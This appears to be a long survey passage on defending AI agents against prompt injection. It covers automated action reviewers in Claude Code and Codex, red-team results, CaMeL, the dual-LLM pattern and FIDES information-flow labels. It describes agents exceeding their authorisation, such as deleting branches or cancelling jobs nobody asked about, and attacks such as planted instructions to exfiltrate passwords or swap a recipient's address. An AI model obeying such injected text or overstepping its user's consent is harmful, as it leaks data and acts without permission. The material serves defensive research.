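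The reviewer should block the deletion in the branch example, because the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the agent chose the others itself. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code hides tool results from it, and also hides the agent's own explanations so that a hijacked agent can't argue for its action. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent.

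The reviewer therefore can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel. Claude Code supplies some of this missing information itself. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks for unsaved work and gives the reviewer the result.

This describes the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. Anthropic is also moving reviews to its servers, and Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict.

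A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them. When it finds a suspected injection, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attack therefore has to influence the agent despite any warning and then lead to an action the reviewer accepts.

### When the user gets control back

When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to showing approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

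When a program runs Claude Code in the background, there may be nobody to answer an approval prompt. In the March design, such a run ended after too many blocked actions. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

Users can set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to keep the agent from uploading code. The reviewer treats this as a reason to block, but the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must be guaranteed. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

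### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became the default on 14 August for users who had not chosen another setting, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). The change first covered new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

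On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety results it had published in August covered only Claude Code. They provide little evidence of how well the reviewer judges an email or a calendar change, where the harm may depend on the recipient.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April. It answers only the requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly requests to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After a denial, the agent found another way to proceed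 in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, the one in Codex normally sees tool results, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. This gives it more evidence about an action but exposes it to injected text. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse.

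On artificial test cases, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped on its own initiative. It stopped 99.3% of injected attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for injected attempts fell to 90.2% when data tampering and destructive deletion were included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

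### Why it is neither human approval nor structural separation

Like a person answering an approval prompt, an automated reviewer judges a specific action just before it runs, and it can consider what the user seems to want. But no person has agreed to the action, so the reviewer has to infer consent from earlier messages, and it can infer broader consent than the user gave.

Auto mode also uses ideas from structural separation. Code applies fixed rules before any model evaluates an action, and Claude Code keeps most untrusted content away from the reviewer. However, the agent that proposes the actions still reads that content. If an injection leads it to propose a harmful action that looks reasonable, only a model's judgement can stop it. Structural separation would prevent the content from determining the action.

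The sandbox gives Codex a firmer limit, which holds however persuasive an injection is. But once the reviewer approves a request to leave the sandbox, that protection no longer covers the action. Trębacz and colleagues accept this so that the system can handle situations no fixed rule covers.

### Harm in real sessions

Besides the tester experiment, Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

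Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower share at every severity level it tested.

These percentages depend on which sessions the safety system flags. Suppose 63 of 10,000 manual sessions and 63 of 10,000 auto mode sessions involve serious harm. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode has prevented no serious harm. Flagging could also be biased in the other direction and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates that would settle this.

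Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may also have had different projects or habits from manual users. Their sessions may have run longer, which would give the agent more chances to cause harm and bias the comparison against auto mode. If some manual users had broad permission rules, part of the gap may come from auto mode ignoring those rules rather than from the reviewer's judgement.

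The comparison shows that serious harm occurs in real projects under manual approval, but it can't show how common such harm is in ordinary sessions, how much of it the reviewer prevented, or whether any of it came from prompt injection.

### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied some of the attacks that succeeded and gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the improved reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

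Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had used to make its improvements, so the results on the other attacks are better evidence of progress. On those, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, because the attacks were meant to expose weaknesses.

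In July, Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is a strong result for the Claude models, but it is weak evidence about the reviewer, which had almost no attacks left to stop. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, which would be about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The Codex results are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, since the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and no reviewer.

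The attackers had tuned their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt it to auto mode. Running a scenario ten times also reveals less than ten different scenarios would. The comparison between companies may already be out of date, because OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of projects. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit in the request.

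Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that broke such limits, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The reviewers also blocked some permitted actions. But 132 of the 143 violations across the three products depended on a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so the reviewers could not have known it. A careful person other than the user might also have approved many of these actions.

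The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's reviewer approved 8% of the violations, compared with 67% when they resubmitted the original requests. For Codex, the share fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%. Stating the limits also helped the agents, none of which proposed a violation when they repeated the whole tasks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had earlier found, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, that auto mode approved most violations on the same set of tasks. In Anthropic's own tests in March, its reviewer also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

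Hiding tool results from the reviewer can make this harder. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, while an earlier result shows who owns it. In a test that used the same procedure with several models, reviewers given the limits but not the tool results missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations. With the results, they missed 4%. But more information doesn't guarantee a better decision. Codex's reviewer sometimes rated an action as poorly authorised and approved it anyway because the likely damage seemed limited.

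### Do the remaining misses matter?

Willison pointed out that an 89% catch rate leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Less than two weeks after the default changed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few runs, the reviewer blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox. Willison later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent was not following hidden instructions.

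Anthropic replies that the automated reviewer should be compared with what people actually do. That is a good argument for replacing routine prompts, since most users approve nearly all of them. It is less persuasive for someone who reviews carefully or faces a determined attacker, because the attacker needs to find only one action that the automated reviewer allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

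### Does one model share another's weaknesses?

By default, auto mode uses one Claude model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. A reviewer from another company would help only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that combining different model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot.

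Giving automated reviewers different evidence may help more than using different models. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested 12 small models that decided whether to approve supplier payments, each using one of three sources. Every attack that reliably led a model to approve a fraud came through a single source and fooled only models that read that source. Requiring approval from models with at least two different sources was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

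This supports Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the reviewer, but hiding them doesn't help when both models misread the user's request. A person might notice such an error, but Anthropic's testers rarely caught what its reviewer missed. Zanolini's results suggest also adding ordinary code. One attack defeated every possible approval rule for the 12 models, but adding a program that compared payment details made a safe rule possible again.

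### What users can check

Users can print auto mode's default rules, but a block usually comes with only the rule's name, such as "Data Exfiltration". If the reviewer approves an action by mistake, the action runs, and a user who isn't following the session may never find out.

Outside researchers also have limited access. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code or made its reviewer available separately, so *Ajar* (2026) had to test the reviewer inside Claude Code. It could score only the actions the agent proposed, which left gaps in the results.

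OpenAI publishes the code and default policy for Auto-review, and users can edit the policy. They can read the policy to see what the reviewer should block, but they still need to test how reliably the model follows it.

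## How can an agent plan its actions without reading untrusted content?

An agent can choose its actions from the user's request alone, before any model reads the untrusted content. A planner model chooses the actions and can call tools, but it never sees the content, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. An injected instruction may still mislead the quarantined model, but it doesn't reach the planner.

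### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed this division of work in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, after predicting that approval prompts would probably fail because of approval fatigue.

A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores their results. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner has the controller display `$VAR2` to the user.

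If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it but can only write text. The planner never reads that text, so it doesn't delete the inbox.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts emails into "urgent" and "not urgent", the controller can check that the answer is one of those two categories and pass it to the planner. An attacker could get an email into the wrong category, but could not use the answer to give the planner an instruction.

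Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection. The planner treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text pasted from a hostile web page. The user also reads the quarantined model's output, which may be deceptive. Links and images in a reply can leak private data, so Willison recommended limiting them to approved sites.

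### A correct plan with the wrong address

The two-model design protects the choice of actions, but not the details those actions use. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes list Bob's address and the document he wanted.

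The planner can work out the steps without opening the notes: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model must read the notes to extract the address, and an attacker who had tampered with them could make it return a different one. The controller would then send the document to the attacker. The attacker does not need to add an action, because sending an email is already part of the plan. Willison acknowledged that the original proposal had missed this flaw.

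### How CaMeL carries out the request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and tracks where each detail came from. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, a programming language that models already write well. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

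```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes, type=EmailAddress)
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and replaces Willison's controller. It calls a tool only when the program reaches that call. In the program's second line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and requires an email address in return. The model therefore can't return a paragraph of text, but it can still return an attacker's email address.

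The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Suppose the notes are a file that many people can edit, and the document is a budget that only the user and Bob may read. The label on `address` records that the address came from the notes, and the label on `document` names the user and Bob as permitted readers. When the program computes one value from others, the new value's label is based on theirs.

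Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which in CaMeL is a short Python function. The function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for email might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If the address is Bob's, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, it can refuse or ask the user.

The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be good enough. The company that runs the planner would then see the request but not the notes or the budget.

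### What the program stops and what the policy stops

Suppose someone adds an instruction to the notes telling the assistant to also forward the user's recent mail. The program has no such step, and nothing in the notes can add one. The instruction fails even if the quarantined model follows it completely, and no policy or detector has to recognise the attack.

If the tampered notes instead cause the quarantined model to return an outsider's address, the program still runs as planned and tries to send the budget to that address. The policy blocks the transfer because the outsider is not a permitted reader of the budget.

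A tampered document name is harder to defend against. If the quarantined model names a salary file that Bob isn't allowed to read, the same policy blocks the email. But if Bob is allowed to read that file, he receives the wrong document. A stricter policy could require approval whenever an attachment's name came from an untrusted source, but in this task it always does, so the user would see a prompt every time.

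Checking only the recipient is not enough, as in the earlier case of the invoice file sent to an auditor. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) found that such a check let a coding agent send a secret to an approved service.

In the earlier mail example, a fixed program would stop the agent from marking the deadline notice as read, because a request to check for urgent messages needs only steps for searching and summarising. The quarantined model could still leave the notice out of the summary.

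### How many tasks CaMeL completes

In the latest version of the CaMeL paper, the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version reported 67% for CaMeL.

That comparison may make CaMeL look worse than it would be in practice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evaluations require the defended agent to finish without human help, so a task can fail because a policy blocks a necessary action. The undefended agent runs every action it proposes, as if a person had approved them all. In everyday use, the user could approve the blocked action.

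*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks were turned on. With the checks off, CaMeL still prevents untrusted content from adding actions, but it doesn't stop a planned payment from going to the wrong account.

Another rerun produced a much lower completion rate. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's published code to its own test setup. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the competing defence completed 59. A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, but the gap between 30% and 77% is still a reason not to expect every developer to get the higher figure.

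CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the planner is more capable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegated work to four specialist agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL setup, without policies, lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

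### Planning for results the planner can't see

Some tasks are lost because CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it has never seen. An ordinary agent can read a search result and find the date in it, but CaMeL's planner needs to know the format beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of each tool's output, as CaMeL's developers had done in their own tests. Developers have to write these descriptions only once for each set of tools.

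The planner can also write branches, such as one set of steps for when a colleague is free and another for when they are busy. But it cannot foresee every case, and for some requests, the actions depend on the untrusted content. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs its own action. The planner can't plan those actions without reading the list. FIDES, a related system, lets the planner read such content if necessary, but then restricts what the agent may do.

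Agents that operate a computer screen are an extreme case because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) still had the planner write the whole program in advance. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, and a second step checks whether the description matches something the planner expected, such as a cookie banner. This check returns only yes or no, which the interpreter uses to choose a branch the planner has already written.

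These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallback steps that did not run. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. So planning in advance is possible even without access to the screen, but it reduces task completion far more than it does with email and calendar tools.

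Writing the program first also lets software check the whole plan before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues built such a check. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval step only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. Their system examines every path through the program beforehand and returns any that break the rule, so that the planner can repair them. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

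### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted content. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

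The action-selector pattern restricts the agent the most. The model responds to a request by choosing from a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. A customer service assistant could send someone a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings, but it could not read the order to answer a question about it.

With plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls before reading any results and cannot change the list afterwards. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan would be to read the calendar and email the boss at a fixed address. A malicious calendar entry could alter the message but not the recipient. The plan has to be specific, because if it only names the tools and leaves the details open, an injection may be able to misuse tools that seem harmless.

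The map-reduce pattern suits large collections of documents. A separate model reads each file and gives a tightly limited answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. Another step then combines the answers and emails the matching files to the accounts department. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be wrongly included, but they can't affect how the models judge the other files. Because no model reads the documents together, the agent can't easily notice that two invoices contradict each other.

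Willison's two-model design is the fourth pattern, and its planner cannot see the content it works with. CaMeL is an example of the fifth, code-then-execute, in which the planner writes a full program. A program can express more complicated tasks than a list of calls, but the agent cannot improvise because the program has to cover every situation in advance.

The last pattern, context minimisation, mainly defends against hostile text in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's assistant for a quote and includes an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. The instruction can't influence the reply, but the model also loses legitimate details, such as the tone or format the customer asked for.

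These restrictions matter more for some jobs than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant would lose little by planning first, because the content of a message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. The plan does need some flexibility, since a request such as telling regular collaborators about a holiday involves an unknown number of emails to people the assistant has yet to identify.

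One proposal for a coding agent that needs outside documentation is to have a quarantined model reduce the documentation to a strict technical description, with function names limited to perhaps 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper that proposed this, questioned whether even that was safe, since a short name might still suggest a harmful action. Restricting the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers would remove that risk.

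*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of the guiding principle. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same rules, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if an injection reveals only what the imaginary agent would also reveal. The proof shows that this holds if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call.

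The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. It covers leaks of information but not other damage, such as deleted files. The rule is also too strict for many tasks, because an agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to it. A two-model design avoids this problem by keeping the message away from the planner.

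### What the designs guarantee

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls always follow a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. The second is that the policies apply to every call. Without policies, CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity.

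Control-flow integrity prevents untrusted content, however persuasive it is, from adding a tool call to the program. The content can still change the values the program uses, and thereby influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. They tested CaMeL-style agents without policies because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so a general rule about clicks would mean little.

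The quarantined model can also put secrets in its answers. In Dongol's model of the two-model design, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but the attacker can make that answer depend on everything the quarantined model received. If a developer gives the quarantined model both a stranger's email and the user's account number, an injection in the email could make it include the number in a draft reply. Giving it only what each question requires reduces this risk, and a policy on the reply can catch some of the remaining leaks.

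The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The user's request must contain no hostile text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies this assumption as a gap, along with manipulated output and indirect leaks. The tools must work as described, and the planner must write a suitable program, because even a protected program can do the wrong thing. The tool descriptions must also be trustworthy, because the planner reads them. *SPA* (2026) describes ACE, a system that relaxes this requirement by having the planner work from abstract descriptions of what the task needs, without seeing the installed tools' names or descriptions.

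The policies also work only if the labels are correct. The CaMeL paper describes its security as provable, but Garby and colleagues note that the paper has no general proof that the label tracking is sound. They found that the tracking misses some indirect flows of information and does not cover the surrounding code that reruns failed programs. These gaps weaken the protection of secrets, but they don't let untrusted text rewrite the plan. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking has a computer-checked proof. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

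CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. When one agent delegates work to another, it may copy untrusted text into the instructions it sends, and the second agent's planner will treat that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can let an attack succeed against a group of agents even if each has its own CaMeL setup. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

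A test of multi-CaMeL used a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL setup for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the benchmark's attacks were too weak to test every model. But all the attacks that got past the separate setups used text that one agent had passed to another as an instruction, a route that multi-CaMeL closes.

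## How do labels on data decide which actions may run?

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. The planner can therefore choose its actions one at a time, as an undefended agent does, instead of writing a complete program first, as CaMeL's planner must.

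Information-flow control long predates AI agents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning observed that most access controls governed who could open a file but not where its contents went next. Labels help because they stay with the data as programs copy and combine it.

### How labels combine

A FIDES label has two parts. The first records whether the data is trusted, like the user's request, or untrusted, like an email from a stranger. The second lists the people who may read the data. For an email, the system can list the sender and the recipients.

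When an agent produces new data *z* from *x* and *y*, the new data gets the join of their labels, written with the symbol ⊔:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both original labels. If either source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one report, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of the two.

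Denning showed that labels with a suitable ordering form a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have exactly one join. The order in which an agent combines its sources therefore does not affect the resulting label. For example, a summary of ten emails gets the same label regardless of the order in which the agent reads them.

The rule is deliberately cautious because FIDES can't reliably determine which parts of the input affected a model's output. Even a one-line summary that reveals nothing private gets the strictest combination of its sources' labels.

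### The two main policies

Kolluri and colleagues consider two policies from FIDES sufficient for most practical uses. Under the trusted-action policy, a consequential action may run only if the agent chose it in a trusted context, meaning that the planner's input contained nothing untrusted. Developers can also require some of the action's arguments to be trusted, such as the account receiving a payment. Under the permitted-flow policy, the agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

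The permitted-flow policy limits what an email can reveal and to whom, but an injection can still make the agent send one. The trusted-action policy prevents that. However, it lets the agent share private data when the decision to do so came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it.

Developers can combine the policies differently for each tool. In tests by Costa and colleagues, the agent could send a message if the action satisfied either policy, but could add people to a calendar event only if the action satisfied both. Payments, deletions and password changes had to satisfy the trusted-action policy.

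### An example with two emails

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has also written to Alex. If the system treats both emails as untrusted, the labels are:

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
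| Priya's email | Untrusted | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's email | Untrusted | Alex, Marco |
| A reply based on both | Untrusted | Alex |

Suppose the assistant reads both emails and then tries to reply to Marco. The reply fails the permitted-flow policy because Marco isn't a permitted reader, and it fails the trusted-action policy because the assistant chose it after reading untrusted text. The code can block the reply or ask Alex. This protects the sales figures even if Marco didn't intend an attack and the assistant made a mistake.

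Suppose Priya had copied Marco on the original email. The email's permitted readers would be Alex, Priya and Marco, and a reply based on both emails could go to Alex or Marco. The assistant could answer Marco without asking, because he would already have the figures.

The same rule can block harmless messages. In the first case, the assistant couldn't thank Priya after reading both emails, because its context would include Marco's email, which Priya isn't allowed to read. If it had read only Priya's email, it could have replied to her.

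Labels can also make an approval prompt more informative. Microsoft's sample policy for a Teams channel compares the channel's members with the message's permitted readers. If the message fails both policies, the prompt lists who would gain access to the information. This gives the user a specific fact to judge, which many of the prompts discussed earlier lack.

### What happens when the agent reads untrusted text

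In the simplest design, the agent keeps one label for its entire context, which includes the conversation and all tool results so far. The agent combines each new result's label with the context's label, so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. The trusted-action policy then blocks every later consequential action, including those the user requested.

Lecture notes from Purdue University describe a similar rule, the low-water mark, in Biba's integrity model. A program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies this rule to helper agents, which can use tools but face restrictions once they read untrusted data.

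Dongol treats FIDES's trusted-action policy, when applied to the whole context, as an instance of the tool-withdrawal rule in the proof described earlier. Withdrawing a tool too late may let an injected call run, for example if the agent loses its email tool only after it has read a hostile message.

The confidentiality part of the context's label becomes stricter in the same way. In another of Microsoft's examples, a coding agent reads a stranger's report in a public code repository and then opens a private repository. Its context is now untrusted and private, so the policy stops it from posting publicly. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without asking for approval.

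Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that when a tool call fails because its label is too restrictive, reading more data cannot make it acceptable. For the call to run, someone has to authorise it, or an approved process has to change the data or its label.

### Hiding text behind variables

FIDES delays the problem by storing restricted text in variables, much as Willison's two-model design does. It hides only the parts of a tool's result that would make the context's label stricter. When the planner fetches an email, its context might include the arrival time but only a variable name in place of the body. The context stays trusted because the hidden text hasn't entered it.

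In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user of a simulated Slack account asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The channel names are untrusted, so FIDES hides them from the agent. The agent requests the messages in each channel, finds that one has none, and passes the variable containing that channel's name to the tool that adds people. It completes the task without reading any channel name.

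The action and its arguments can also have different labels. If the planner has read nothing untrusted when it decides to send a message, the decision is trusted even if the message contains text from the web. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

Sometimes the planner needs to read the hidden text before it can decide what to do. FIDES lets it inspect a variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label, and the trusted-action policy may block the planner's next action. CaMeL doesn't allow this because its planner finishes writing the program before any tool runs.

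### Does the task depend on the content?

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response work whatever the data contains. Sending the user's last three emails to a colleague is an example, because the agent can fetch and send them using variables to refer to their text.

Summarising the emails before sending them is also data-independent, because the quarantined model writes the summary and the planner passes it on without reading it. As with CaMeL, an injection could still make the summary empty or misleading.

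In a data-dependent task, the right steps depend on what the agent finds. For example, an agent asked to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one can't choose the right actions without learning something from the emails.

FIDES can limit how much information reaches the planner. For example, the planner has the quarantined model check for a meeting request and return yes or no, and inspects only that answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

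The answer still comes from untrusted text, so the basic trusted-action policy would block the calendar event. FIDES can add the type of answer to its label, ranking yes-or-no answers as the most limited, followed by choices from a fixed list, then free text. A developer can write a policy that accepts yes-or-no answers from untrusted sources, much like the exception in Willison's design. An attacker could still cause the agent to create an unwanted event and choose its details.

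Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell from a single run whether an accepted answer was harmless or leaked information. Small answers also add up, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Costa and colleagues did not test this exception.

They also classified AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that an agent can complete just by passing data between tools, 51 that also need the quarantined model, and 20 that depend on the content of the data. Most of the tasks therefore don't require the planner to read untrusted text, although the proportion varies widely between settings.

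### How many attacks FIDES stopped

Without a defence, an agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the injected attacks in AgentDojo. When FIDES hid untrusted text but didn't enforce its policies, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could inspect the hidden text and then act on it. When FIDES also enforced its policies, no attacks succeeded.

A stricter version of the agent, which could not inspect variables and had no quarantined model, also stopped every attack, even without policy checks. Hiding the text was enough to block these attacks, but it also kept the agent from doing many ordinary tasks properly.

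FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo recorded three successes with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and excluded them. Across their tests, they excluded cases where the benchmark counted a blocked call as a success, where the policies deliberately allowed the action, or where the injection changed only the agent's text. For example, the policies allowed an injection to post a Slack message if it contained no links and everyone in the channel could already read the information.

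The labels also suited the benchmark unusually well. AgentDojo doesn't provide labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer protecting a real mailbox wouldn't know in advance which types of data attacks would use.

This matters more than the attackers' use of fixed text, which is a serious weakness in tests of defences that rely on a model's judgement. Rewriting an email may make it more persuasive to a model, but it doesn't change the email's label. An attacker would do better to look for unlabelled data or an action that the policy allows.

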